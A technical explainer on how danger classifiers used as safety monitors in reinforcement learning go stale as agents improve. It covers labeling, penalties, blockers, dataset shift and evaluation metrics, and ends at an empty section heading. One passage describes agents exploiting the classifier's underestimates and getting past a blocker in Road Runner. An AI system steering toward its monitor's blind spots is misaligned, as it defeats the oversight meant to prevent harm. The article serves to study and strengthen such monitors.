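# How danger classifiers go stale as reinforcement-learning agents improve

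## What a danger classifier does during training

A danger classifier is a model that estimates how likely an agent is to fail within the next few steps. Engineers use it in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, to keep the agent away from crashes, falls and other events it should never cause. They train the classifier on the agent's past failures. As the agent keeps learning, it visits different states and fails less often, so the classifier's examples eventually stop matching the agent's current behavior. A classifier is called stale when this mismatch has increased its errors.

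### The learning loop

At each step the agent observes a state, such as a camera image or a list of positions and speeds, and chooses an action. The environment returns the next state and a reward, a number that is high when the step went well. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, and training changes the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. An episode is one run from a starting state until the agent reaches the goal, fails or runs out of time. Many algorithms also store past experience in a replay buffer and train on batches from it as well as on the latest steps. A checkpoint is a copy of the policy saved at one point in training.

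A hypothetical robot carries parcels through a warehouse. It earns a reward for each delivery, and hitting a shelf is a failure that ends the episode. At an early checkpoint, the robot runs 1,000 episodes, averaging 20 steps each, and hits a shelf in 400 of the episodes.

### Why reward alone teaches little about rare failures

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating safety as one more reward term, such as a large penalty each time the robot hits a shelf, because a violation may be rare, catastrophic and unacceptable even during training. The penalty also comes too late to prevent the first collision. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) points out that an agent without a model of its environment will not avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action or a similar one. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj,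 Kumar and colleagues, 2020) concludes that an agent which learns purely online from a yes-or-no failure signal must fail a few times.

Once failures have become rare, evidence is scarce. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) explains that most data from self-driving cars contain no crash or near miss and contribute little to the estimate of how the policy should change, so that estimate depends on a few events and has a large variance.

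The agent can also forget what it was penalized for. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, found that large negative rewards stop working once the failed episodes have dropped out of the replay buffer, because nothing in the remaining data discourages a return to the same states. Saunders and colleagues tested this explanation in the video game Pong, where they blocked the agent from entering the bottom of the screen and penalized each attempt. An agent that had mastered the game still tried to go there about 0.012 times per episode. Removing the randomness from its choices did not help (the rate was 0.079). Switching off learning cut the rate to 0.003, and doing both cut it to zero. This is fairly direct evidence that continued learning caused the forgetting, though it comes from one simple game.

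### The label and the warning horizon

A danger classifier learns to predict whether a failure will occur within the next *k* steps, where *k* is the warning horizon (Lipton and colleagues call it the "fear radius"). The state at step *t* is labeled 1 if a failure occurs at any step from *t* + 1 to *t* + *k*, and 0 otherwise. The classifier's score, *F*(*s*), estimates the probability that the label of state *s* is 1.

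A rule from Lipton and colleagues labels the states automatically. When an episode ends in failure, the rule marks the last *k* states before the failure as dangerous, or all of them if the episode had fewer than *k*. It marks a state as safe only after *k* further steps pass without a failure. The table shows one run, in which the robot hits a shelf at step 13, labeled with three values of the horizon *k*.

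| Steps | Situation | *k* = 2 | *k* = 5 | *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Leaving the dock | safe | safe | safe |
| 3–7 | Crossing open floor | safe | safe | dangerous |
| 8–10 | Entering an aisle too fast, still able to brake | safe | dangerous | dangerous |
| 11–12 | Too late to brake | dangerous | dangerous | dangerous |

With a horizon of 2, the classifier learns to recognize collisions that the robot can no longer prevent. With a horizon of 10, it receives danger labels for open floor that the robot also crosses safely in hundreds of other runs, so the best it can do there is predict an intermediate probability of danger.

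Lipton and colleagues encountered the short-horizon problem in Cart-Pole, a standard exercise in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. With a horizon of 5, some runs survived for millions of steps and others failed repeatedly. In the failing runs, the score rose above zero for exactly the five moves before the pole fell, when it was too late for the agent to correct course. This diagnosis comes from inspecting runs by hand, but it fits the mechanics of the task. They settled on a horizon of 20. A horizon of 5 worked well in another toy task, where the agent needs only a few steps of notice to escape.

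Danger is harder to predict further in advance. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) tried to predict falls into lava in the platform game CoinRun, and found them much easier to predict one step ahead than ten. They based their predictions on the averages and disagreements of five agents' value estimates, not on a trained classifier. The Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning Group, describing its own work, adds that a jump can take about five steps to land and that the agent cannot steer in mid-air. The accurate one-step warning therefore comes too late for the agent to avoid the lava.

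There are alternatives to a fixed window. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) predicts failures of robots whose policies turn camera images and written instructions into movements. On its larger simulated benchmark, training on the stretch before the failure and discarding everything after it gave earlier detection than using a fixed window or labeling every step of a failed run. But the failures are ordinary botched tasks, and the policies do not change during the test. *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (2025) replaces the yes-or-no label with the number of steps until a violation, up to a fixed limit. Adding up the predicted probabilities for steps 1 to *k* gives a danger score for any horizon *k* below the limit.

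All of these labels record what one particular agent did next. Lipton and colleagues also formally define danger in a way that doesn't depend on the policy. Under this definition, a state is dangerous if the shortest route to a catastrophe takes fewer than *k* steps. A robot that drives right up to a shelf and always stops in time is therefore in danger, even though it is labeled safe.

### Three uses of the score

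The mildest use is a penalty. Lipton and colleagues worked with Q-learning, in which the agent keeps an estimate *Q* of the future reward from each action *a* in each state *s*. Their intrinsic fear method moves that estimate toward

*r* + max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) − *λF*(*s′*),

where *r* is the reward just received, *s′* is the next state, the maximum runs over the next actions *a′*, and *λ* sets the weight of the penalty. A plain penalty falls only on the failure itself; this one also falls on the states that lead up to it. The cost in performance is small if danger really is avoidable. They prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a share *ε* of its time in danger states, the penalty costs at most *λε* in average reward. With *λ* = 0.5 and *ε* = 0.02 that is 0.01. The guarantee supposes an accurate classifier, and false alarms on a route that the robot needs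 can cost far more.

Blocking is stricter and requires a score for the action as well as the state. In a small grid world with lava, Kenton and colleagues used a classifier to check the agent's preferred action. If the estimated probability of catastrophe exceeded 0.5, they rejected the action and tried the next best one, ending the episode if none passed. This reduced catastrophes, but given more than 100 training environments, the agent with the blocker solved fewer new environments than the agent without it. They suggest that false alarms may be the reason. A blocker helps only when a different action at the last moment can still prevent the catastrophe. Saunders and colleagues call such catastrophes "locally avoidable" and restricted their experiments, which used a blocker trained on human decisions, to them.

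When one substitute action is not enough, a second policy can take over. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) trained a task policy to pursue reward and a recovery policy to reduce estimated risk. Whenever the task policy proposed an action with estimated risk above a threshold, the recovery policy acted instead. The ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times better than the next best method's in simulation, and about 3 times better on a physical robot. The risk estimate came from a safety critic, but a danger classifier can trigger the same switch.

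Blocking and handover depend only on whether the score crosses the threshold, but a penalty depends on the score's size. A score of 0.6 where the true probability is 0.2 therefore triples the penalty, even if 0.6 is below the threshold.

### Danger classifiers and safety critics

A safety critic estimates the probability of failure over the long run, without a fixed horizon, and it learns partly from its own later estimates. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train theirs toward

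*Q*<sub>safe</sub>(*s*, *a*) = *I*(*s*) + (1 − *I*(*s*)) · *γ* · E[*Q*<sub>safe</sub>(*s′*, *a′*)],

where *I*(*s*) is 1 in a failure state and 0 elsewhere, E is the average over what may happen next under the policy, and *γ*, a discount below 1, limits how far back the signal travels. If failure is certain and *γ* is 0.9, the target is 0.73 three steps before it and 0.12 twenty steps before it. A danger classifier with a horizon of 5 would have labels of 1 and 0 at the same two points.

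The critic can be trained on a single step of experience immediately, while the classifier can't be trained on a step until its outcome is known. But the critic's training target depends on its own estimate for the next state, so any error in that estimate carries over into the target. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (2025) argues that predicting a long-run sum of costs is needlessly hard when the designer only wants to know whether a violation will happen at all, and treats that as a classification problem. It is also easier to tell when the classifier's score has gone stale, because anyone can check it against recorded outcomes after *k* steps.

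### The quantities to watch

Suppose the robot's classifier has a warning horizon of 5 and raises an alarm at any score of 0.5 or more. The 1,000 early episodes contain 20,000 states. Each of the 400 failed episodes has at least five states before the collision.

| Quantity | Meaning | Value for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | Share of episodes that contain a failure | 400 of 1,000, or 40% |
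| Danger rate | Share of visited states that precede a failure by at most *k* steps | 400 × 5 = 2,000 of 20,000, or 10% |
| State distribution | How often the current policy visits each state | 6,000 of 20,000 states lie in narrow aisles, or 30% |
| Recall | Share of dangerous states that set off an alarm | 1,600 of 2,000, or 80% |
| False-alarm rate | Share of safe states that set off an alarm | 900 of 18,000, or 5% |
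| Precision | Share of alarms that occur in dangerous states | 1,600 of 2,500, or 64% |
| Calibration | Agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies | Of 500 states with scores near 0.3, 150 are dangerous, or 30% |

The danger rate is the classifier's base rate, and it depends on both the agent and the horizon the designer chooses. A horizon of 3 would lower the danger rate to 6% and leave the failure rate at 40%. Bharadhwaj and colleagues use a discounted form of the state distribution, which gives early steps of an episode more weight than late ones, but the simple count is enough here.

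Precision follows from three of the other numbers by Bayes' rule, which Podolinsky and colleagues apply to whole robot runs. For single states it reads

precision = (danger rate × recall) / (danger rate × recall + (1 − danger rate) × false-alarm rate),

which gives 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045) = 0.64 for the robot. It is easy to be too comfortable with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It amounts to 900 false alarms in 1,000 episodes, almost one per episode, and a blocker would act on every one of them.

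### The policy and the classifier shape each other

The policy determines which states the agent visits and what it does next, so it produces both the classifier's examples and their labels. The classifier's score then changes the reward or the permitted actions, which changes the policy, and the new policy produces different data. Saunders and colleagues note that this feedback makes the task different from standard classification. In their Pong experiment, the agent at first produced one catastrophic observation in every 166, but only about one in 100,000 after it had learned to avoid the forbidden zone.

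Old data can also be misleading about a state that the agent still visits. Srinivasan and colleagues explain that a critic trained on all the data since the start of a run can rate a cautious action as unsafe because the early, nearly random policy followed it with reckless ones. Similarly, the robot's fast entry into the aisle is dangerous under a policy that never brakes, but the same state may be harmless under one that does.

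Lipton and colleagues formalized part of this dependence in a bound on the reward lost to classifier errors. They first assume that the classifier's examples come from the states that the current policy visits. When they allow the policy to change between classifier updates, the bound gains a term proportional to the penalty weight *λ* times the total change in the state distribution. More examples from the old policy do not shrink that term. The change is also not random, because training on reward favors any profitable route where the danger score is wrongly low. Saunders and colleagues' agent found such a route in the game Road Runner.

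## Working out what has changed: the danger rate, the states visited or the meaning of a label

The extra term in Lipton and colleagues' bound accounts for a change in which states the policy visits, but the bound treats the danger of each state as fixed. In an actual training run, that danger also changes, because the agent learns to escape situations that used to end in failure. An engineer needs to know which change has happened, because old labels are still correct for states the agent now avoids but wrong for states it has learned to handle.

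### Visits and outcomes

Suppose an engineer takes checkpoint *t*, runs it for some thousands of steps and records every state *s* with its danger label *y*, which is 1 or 0. The probability of drawing a given pair from this record is

*P*<sub>t</sub>(*s*, *y*) = *d*<sub>t</sub>(*s*) × *p*<sub>t</sub>(*y* | *s*).

Here *d*<sub>t</sub>(*s*) is the state distribution under policy *t*. The other factor, *p*<sub>t</sub>(*y* | *s*), is the probability of the label if policy *t* carries on from that state. Adding up the dangerous part over all states gives the danger rate:

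danger rate at *t* = Σ<sub>s</sub> *d*<sub>t</sub>(*s*) × *p*<sub>t</sub>(1 | *s*).

The second factor depends on the policy, because a danger label reflects what the agent did next. In many other classification problems, the label doesn't depend on how the input was collected. Whether an X-ray shows a fracture, for example, doesn't depend on which hospital took it. The policy can affect a danger label more when the horizon is longer. If the classifier scores a state together with an action, and the horizon is a single step, the environment alone determines the outcome. With a horizon of 20, the agent takes 19 more actions, which might still prevent the failure.

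In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) allow for a related uncertainty when they train a failure predictor for a simulated four-legged robot. They multiply the weight of each dangerous example by *γ*<sup>n</sup>, where *γ* is at most 1 and *n* is the number of steps until the failure, because they consider the label more reliable when the failure is close.

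Dataset shift is statisticians' term for any difference between the joint distribution of inputs and labels in training and the one in use. The term comes from the collection *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) compared existing definitions and found that researchers gave the same concept different names and also reused names across concepts. Their formal definitions are the usual reference, but applying them to an agent that is still learning takes some care.

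### Two policies in one warehouse

The numbers in the example below are invented and simple enough to check by hand. A new warehouse robot can fail by rolling off the edge of a loading ramp or colliding with a forklift at a blind crossing. "Danger" in the table means the probability of a failure within the warning horizon, which is again 5 steps.

| Place | Early policy: share of steps | Early policy: danger | Late policy: share of steps | Late policy: danger |
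|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp edge | 10% | 0.40 | 4% | 0.005 |
| Blind crossing | 2% | 0.50 | 0.06% | 0.50 |
| Open floor | 88% | 0 | 95.94% | 0 |

The early danger rate is 0.10 × 0.40 + 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.05, or 5%. The late rate is 0.04 × 0.005 + 0.0006 × 0.50 = 0.0005, or 0.05%, a hundred times lower. The robot has learned to brake at the ramp edge. It hasn't learned a similar way to stay safe at the crossing, where it can't see the forklift coming, so it mostly takes another route.

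Now suppose that the engineer trained a danger classifier on the early policy and then froze it, and that the classifier had learned the early probabilities perfectly. On the states that the late policy visits, its average score is

0.04 × 0.40 + 0.0006 × 0.50 = 0.0163,

or 1.63%. That is about 33 times the true danger rate. The whole excess comes from the ramp edge, where the score is 80 times too high. At the crossing the score is still exactly right. If the score feeds a penalty with weight *λ* = 0.5, the robot pays 0.20 for each step at the edge, when an accurate score would cost it 0.0025. The penalty therefore goes on pushing the robot away from a ramp that it can now use almost safely, and the classifier had no flaw at all on the day it was frozen.

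### Covariate shift, concept shift and label shift

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs (covariates) changes, but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. If the robot had changed its routes and learned nothing about braking, the danger rate would have fallen to 1.63%, and the frozen classifier would still be right everywhere. Tasche (2023) explains in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* that, under covariate shift, the new rate of a class is the average of its old probabilities over the new inputs. The observed danger rate is 0.05%, so something besides the routes has changed.

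The rule holds only if the old policy also visited every state that the new policy visits, a condition that matters a good deal in reinforcement learning. If the late robot starts working on an upper floor that the early one never reached, the old examples contain no information about that floor, and the classifier's scores there are extrapolations. Covariate shift can also cause errors in states that the old policy did visit. Moreno-Torres and colleagues construct a case in which the relation between input and label never changes, but a boundary fitted to the old inputs misclassifies more of the new ones. A real classifier is fitted mainly to the states where it had plenty of data, and the agent may since have moved to states where it had little.

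Concept shift means that the same state now has a different probability of danger. At the robot's ramp edge, for example, that probability has fallen from 0.40 to 0.005. If the robot had learned to brake but kept its old routes, the danger rate would have been 0.10 × 0.005 + 0.02 × 0.50, or 1.05%. Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve the term for cases where the input distribution stays the same, but here it is more useful to apply it to any change in *p*<sub>t</sub>(*y* | *s*), even if the robot also visits different states. *RTPO* (2026), which trains language-model agents on tasks with many turns, makes the related point that a few failed continuations do not prove a state is beyond rescue, because some future policy might recover from it.

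Label shift, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call prior probability shift, means that the danger rate changes and everything within the two classes stays the same. Dangerous states become rarer, but the mix of places among them does not change, and neither does the mix among safe states. Suppose that training had removed 99 of every 100 dangerous steps at both the edge and the crossing, and had left the safe steps alone. The danger rate would have fallen to about 0.05%, just as in the table, and the edge would still supply 80% of the danger. The probability of danger would have dropped from 0.40 to about 0.007 at the edge and from 0.50 to about 0.01 at the crossing. So the frozen scores would be wrong in both places, as *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) warns in general terms: holding the mix within each class fixed does not hold the probability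 of a label given its input fixed. (The closing summary by Moreno-Torres and colleagues states label shift with that second condition, which contradicts their own formal definition and looks like a slip.)

Label shift may never describe a danger classifier exactly. Moreno-Torres and colleagues restrict it to problems where the label causes the input, as a disease causes its symptoms. When an epidemic ends, fewer patients have the disease, but those who do have it look much as before. With a danger classifier, the state and the policy cause the failure. The danger rate falls because the agent avoids some states and handles others better, and these changes would reduce every kind of danger by the same proportion only by coincidence. Label shift is still worth testing for, because the simplest corrections assume it.

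The categories can also overlap. If every state were either certainly dangerous or certainly safe, a drop in the danger rate that left the mix of states within each class unchanged would meet the definitions of both label shift and covariate shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) resolves this by convention, counting a change as covariate shift only if the mix within the classes also changes.

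### Why training usually changes everything at once

Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside the case where both the inputs and the meaning of the labels change, because they consider it rarer than the others and so hard that it is currently "impossible to solve". *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* finds no reason to think it rare, and points out that moving all the inputs in one direction can produce it. We should expect this case with a reinforcement-learning agent, because reward and penalties encourage any change of behavior that reduces failures. The agent may learn to take a detour, which changes the states it visits, and to brake in time, which changes whether a given state leads to failure. Both lower the danger rate.

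There is less reason for pessimism about solving this problem for a danger classifier than for most other classifiers, because each step of the agent's experience gets a correct label *k* steps later without extra labelling work, unless a blocker or a human intervenes.

How much of the robot's improvement comes from its routes and how much from its braking depends on which change is counted first. If the routes are counted first, they lower the danger rate by 3.37 percentage points, and the braking lowers it by another 1.58. If the braking is counted first, it lowers the rate by 3.95 points and the routes lower it by only 1.00, because avoiding the edge helps little once the edge is nearly safe. The frozen classifier's error is 1.58 points in either case, because the classifier applies the early probabilities to the late visits.

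What looks like concept shift may be covariate shift in an input that the classifier doesn't receive. Suppose it receives the robot's position but not its speed. Half of the early visits to the ramp edge were fast, with a danger of 0.795, and half were slow, with a danger of 0.005, so the average was 0.40. A late policy that always approaches slowly has a danger of 0.005 there, as in the table, although no combination of position and speed has become safer. Tasche proves that covariate shift in the full set of inputs remains covariate shift in a reduced set under every new distribution only if the reduced set keeps all the information relevant to the label. Adding speed to the robot's inputs would fix the problem and make the old examples useful again.

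### The failures that remain

In the early data, the ramp edge accounts for 80% of the dangerous steps and the crossing for 20%. In the late data, the crossing accounts for 60% (0.03 of the remaining 0.05 percentage points). Danger fell by a factor of 200 at the edge but only 33 at the crossing, so the crossing's share grew. The same happens with any source of failure that shrinks more slowly than the total.

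Training tends to leave behind failures that are rare, sudden or invisible to the sensors. This is because an agent gets the most practice with frequent failures, and it can only learn to recover if it has some warning and an action that helps. A random sample of the early failures would be mostly ramp edges, so a classifier could score very well on it while being useless at the crossing.

In *BlinkMimic*, Chen (2026) trained a simulated humanoid robot to imitate 40 recorded motion clips. After average performance reached its target, the remaining failures came from a few states that the finished policy reached only after minutes of continuous movement. The states leading up to the hardest spot received about 1% of the practice. They were not especially hard to learn, since a policy trained only on the clip containing that spot stopped failing early.

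Chen's training policy acts with added noise in a randomized simulator, while the finished policy is a smoothed average that runs without noise or randomization, so failure counts from training were a poor guide to where the finished policy fails. Chen therefore tests the finished policy at intervals and directs 15% of restarts to the places where it fails. The benefit is uncertain. Without this step, failed test runs late in training rose from 9 to 18 across three repetitions, but all three took fewer training iterations to reach the target, with an average reduction of 8%.

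Language-model agents show a similar change in how they fail. *RTPO* reports that, on a set of airline tasks, its agent at first often failed by generating text until it hit the length limit. Later, it more often failed by ending the task quickly with a wrong result. The share of runs that failed within five turns rose unevenly from 25% to 59%, but these percentages are consistent with samples of only 32 runs.

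Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, studied models that write advice for an agent during training. They describe early runs as full of coarse mistakes and later ones as limited by subtle defects that are hard to locate. When they froze the model giving advice, it helped less and less as the agent improved. The advice model doesn't estimate probabilities, so the study is better evidence that an agent's failures change as it improves than of how large a danger classifier's error is.

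A classifier that keeps learning from the agent's new experience can also forget earlier dangers. Lipton and colleagues point out that states a trained policy never meets eventually make up a tiny part of the training data, even when the training batches come from the agent's entire past. Ju and colleagues expect a safety predictor in this position to overfit to the current stage of training and forget earlier kinds of failure. The late robot spends 6 steps in 10,000 at the crossing, so training a classifier only on the robot's recent experience would do very little to preserve the prediction that the crossing is dangerous.

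### When the policy finds the classifier's errors

Training on reward can also steer the policy toward the classifier's mistakes. Suppose there is also a wet shortcut behind the racks. The early robot hardly ever took it, and the classifier scores its danger at 0.02 when the true danger is 0.30. With *λ* = 0.5, the penalty is 0.01 per step when it should be 0.15. If the shortcut adds 0.05 of reward per step, the robot will take it, which it would not do if the score were accurate.

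This can happen even if the classifier's errors average out to zero over the whole warehouse. Among routes with about the same reward, the robot ends up on those with the lowest danger scores, and a route may score low because it is safe or because the classifier underestimates its danger. Such underestimates are therefore overrepresented in the states the robot visits. Spam filters have the same problem with spammers, and Moreno-Torres and colleagues observe that such adversaries can cause any kind of dataset shift. Optimization has much the same effect without any intent to deceive, as it did when Saunders and colleagues' agent got past its blocker in Road Runner.

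The average score can hide this. If the late robot spends 0.5% of its steps on the shortcut instead of on open floor, the true danger rate rises from 0.05% to 0.20%, but the average score rises from 1.63% to just 1.64%. The classifier still appears to overestimate danger about eightfold. An engineer who looked only at the averages would scale all its scores down, even though it already misses the danger on the shortcut, which now makes up three-quarters of the total.

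An agent can accept danger for reward without having found an error in the classifier. In the submarine game Seaquest, Lipton and colleagues' agent earned more reward with the fear penalty than without it and lost lives at a similar rate. They suggest that the agent may have reached a strategy in which it is worth trading lives for points. That could happen even with a perfectly accurate classifier if the penalty is too small. High danger scores just before the failures mean that the agent went ahead despite the penalty, while low scores mean that the classifier missed the danger.

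### Telling the causes apart

Before comparing old and new failures, an engineer should check that both came from the same kind of run. A shield, which is a filter that overrides risky actions, changes which failures are recorded as well as how the agent behaves. *Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compared robot runs with and without a shield. The shield rescued five runs that would have failed, but it caused eight that would have succeeded to fail, so successes fell from 40 to 37 out of 46. The shield therefore caused eight of the nine recorded failures. The numbers are small, but a classifier trained on that record would mostly learn how the shield fails. The paper's remedy is to have the shield compute its decisions during data collection without carrying them out, which is practical in a simulator but may be unacceptable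 on a real robot.

Blocking an action also removes the evidence of what it would have led to. Moreno-Torres and colleagues describe the same problem in lending, where a bank never finds out whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. If a blocker always rejects an action in some state, reweighting the record cannot recover the missing outcome.

| Cause | Symptom in a frozen classifier | Data that tell it apart |
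|---|---|---|
| All kinds of danger thin out equally (label shift) | Scores are too high in every risky place, and the mix of failures stays the same | Recent failures, sorted by place and type |
| The policy visits other states (covariate shift) | The average score changes, but scores still match outcomes within each place | Recent visits, and outcomes counted separately for each place |
| The policy recovers from old dangers (concept shift) | Scores are too high in certain places that the agent still visits | Old and new checkpoints, both started from the same saved states |
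| The classifier lacks a relevant input | The same as for concept shift | Outcomes in one place, split by the missing quantity, such as speed |
| The policy exploits low scores | Scores are low just before failures, in places where visits have risen | Scores before recent failures, and the change in visits to each place |
| A blocker or added noise shapes the record | Recorded failures disappear when the blocker or the noise is off | Runs of one checkpoint with the blocker acting and with it only observing |

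Recent states without labels are the easiest data to collect, but Tasche notes that they can't distinguish label shift from covariate shift in general, because many combinations of states and labels fit the same observed states. They can sometimes rule out label shift, though. Under label shift, the late record must be a mixture of the early dangerous steps and the early safe steps. Open floor made up 92.6% of the robot's early safe steps and none of its dangerous ones, so it can make up at most 92.6% of any such mixture. The late robot spends 95.94% of its steps on open floor, which rules out label shift. Covariate shift has no comparable test, since it is compatible with any pattern of visits.

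Tasche also suggests a way to cross-check the 1.63%, which came from averaging the classifier's scores over the new states. The engineer goes back to the old labeled examples and weights each one by how often the new policy visits its state relative to the old policy. For the robot, the weights are 0.4 at the edge and 0.03 at the crossing, and the result is again 1.63%. If the two estimates disagreed, one likely explanation would be that the classifier had never fitted its original data well, which is a different fault from going stale.

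The remaining questions have to be settled by outcomes, which accumulate much faster in some states than in others. In 20,000 late steps, the robot spends about 800 at the ramp edge. The frozen classifier predicts that 320 of these are dangerous, but only about 4 are, so the concept shift there is clear. The same 20,000 steps include only about 12 at the crossing, of which 6 are dangerous. With a warning horizon of 5, those 6 steps may come from only two collisions, far too few to distinguish a danger rate of 0.50 from one of 0.30.

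## Measuring the classifier when failures are scarce

To follow a danger classifier through a training run, an engineer has to repeat the same check at every checkpoint. When failures are as scarce as they are at the blind crossing, the engineer also has to record how many separate failures each result is based on.

### A check for each checkpoint

The classifier's original test set can't reveal staleness because its runs come from the old policy, so each checkpoint needs its own held-out runs.

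1. Freeze the checkpoint and run it for a fixed number of episodes, with any blocker only observing (where that is safe) and with the same exploration noise as in the runs where the score will matter.
2. Store the classifier's score for every state before the classifier learns anything from these episodes.
3. Label each state once its outcome is known, *k* steps later.
4. Divide the episodes, never the single states, into one set for choosing the alarm threshold and another for reporting results.
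5. Plot predicted against observed danger, and report recall at a fixed false-alarm rate together with the number of failures behind it.

The split has to keep each episode whole because neighboring states look almost the same and usually share an outcome. If step 8 of a run is in the training set and step 9 is in the test set, the classifier can get step 9 right by memorizing step 8. *ReAP* (2026), which predicts failures of robot policies, goes further by keeping separate training, validation, calibration and evaluation runs for each combination of policy and benchmark. Step 2 matters most when the classifier keeps learning. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), whose failure monitor learns after every episode, logs each score before any update that uses it.

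To draw the calibration plot, the engineer groups states by score and compares the average score in each group with the share of its states that turned out to be dangerous. The table shows this comparison for the classifier that was trained on the early warehouse policy and then frozen, applied to 200,000 steps of the late policy.

| Score | Place | States | Predicted dangerous | Observed dangerous |
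|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Blind crossing | 120 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.40 | Ramp edge | 8,000 | 3,200 | 40 |
| 0 | Open floor | 191,880 | 0 | 0 |

On the plot, the crossing lies on the diagonal and the ramp edge lies far below it. A real classifier gives states many different scores, most of them close to zero late in training. Ten groups of equal width would therefore put nearly all the states in the first group. Using narrower groups near zero avoids this.

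To measure recall at a fixed false-alarm rate, the engineer first decides how many false alarms are tolerable, then measures how much danger the classifier catches within that limit. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026), which stops coding agents early when they seem likely to fail, measures both per run, as the share of successful runs stopped by mistake and the share of failing runs caught. Counting per run or per failure is usually better for a danger classifier too, because counting per state can hide missed failures. A classifier that raises an alarm in 80% of dangerous states may have warned at four of the five steps before every collision, or at all five steps before four out of five collisions and at none before the fifth.

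*StopLoss* (2026) sets the threshold using only successful runs, which is convenient late in training. It takes the highest score from each run, sorts these peaks from high to low, and puts the threshold just above the first peak that falls outside the budget. With 1,000 successful runs and a budget of 5%, that is the 51st-highest peak, so at most 50 of these runs would set off an alarm. The engineer has to reapply the rule at each checkpoint, since a new policy produces different peaks.

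Papers define some terms differently, and some of the differences can mislead readers. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, "calibration" means that the false-alarm rate on successful episodes matches the operator's target. A classifier can meet that target and still report a danger of 0.40 where the true danger is 0.005. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026), a "false positive" is an unsafe action that the safety critic accepted, so the paper's false-positive rate is a rate of missed danger.

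### Why the area under the ROC curve stays flat

The usual summary of a classifier's performance is the area under its ROC curve, or AUROC. The curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous state scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect separation.

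Recall is measured only on dangerous states and the false-alarm rate only on safe ones, so precision is the only one of the three that depends on how common danger is. At the point on the ROC curve where recall is 80% and the false-alarm rate is 5%, precision is 46% if 5% of states are dangerous, but 0.8% if 0.05% are.

In the warehouse, the frozen classifier's AUROC rises from 0.965 on the early policy's states to 0.992 on the late policy's, because the late robot spends a larger share of its safe time on open floor, which scores zero, and a larger share of its remaining danger is at the crossing, which scores highest. But if the alarm covers the edge and the crossing, precision falls from 42% to 1.2%, and only 100 of the 8,120 alarms in the table above are correct. Anyone who tracked only AUROC would conclude that the classifier was improving.

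Plain accuracy is even less useful. *Uncertainty-Guided Label Rebalancing for CPS Safety Monitoring* (2026) warns that a monitor can be highly accurate overall and still miss critical unsafe states. A classifier that never raised an alarm would be right 99.95% of the time on the late policy.

A common alternative is the area under the precision–recall curve, or AUPRC. *SAFECAST* (2026), which detects failures of robot policies, adds precision–recall curves partly because class imbalance may explain some odd trends in its ROC results. But AUPRC has the opposite weakness because it changes with the base rate. A random ranking has an AUPRC equal to the base rate.

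*DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a rare comparison of failure labels from during and after training. It learns from an agent's training log, which records how each episode ended at the time, to predict whether the trained agent will fail from a given starting configuration, such as a parking layout. For testing, Xu, Wang and colleagues also reran the same configurations with the final agent and compared the two sets of labels.

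| Task | Failure rate, old → new labels | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 2.6% → 1.4% | 0.832 → 0.817 | 0.156 → 0.120 |
| Humanoid robot | 7.0% → 6.6% | 0.806 → 0.802 | 0.210 → 0.198 |
| Driving | 11.5% → 12.8% | 0.830 → 0.829 | 0.393 → 0.422 |

AUROC hardly moves, and AUPRC goes up or down with the failure rate. The changes in AUPRC are no larger than the spread between repetitions, so I would not read much into any single one. They do agree with the arithmetic, though, so AUPRCs from two checkpoints can be compared only if the report gives both danger rates. The same dependence can make a classifier look better than it is. *OS-Themis* (2026) judges whether agents that operate graphical interfaces have succeeded, so its precision rises as the agent improves.

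Neither area measures calibration, because dividing every score by ten leaves both unchanged. Xu and colleagues oversample failures during training, so they treat their scores only as a ranking.

Pooling the checkpoints is misleading in a different way, because a score can do well just by identifying which checkpoint a state came from. In an equal mix of early and late warehouse states, a score that is high for every early state and low for every late one has an AUROC of 0.75, because 99% of the dangerous states come from the early policy. That score contains no information about where the robot is. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) describes the same effect in coding agents. In its toy example, a model succeeds on 90% of easy problems and 10% of hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common. A score based only on the problem's difficulty would have an AUROC of 0.90 without using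 anything that happened in the run. To avoid this effect, *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) compares successes and failures only within the same model and task. The equivalent for a danger classifier is to compare states from the same checkpoint and, where the data allow it, the same place.

### How little five failures prove

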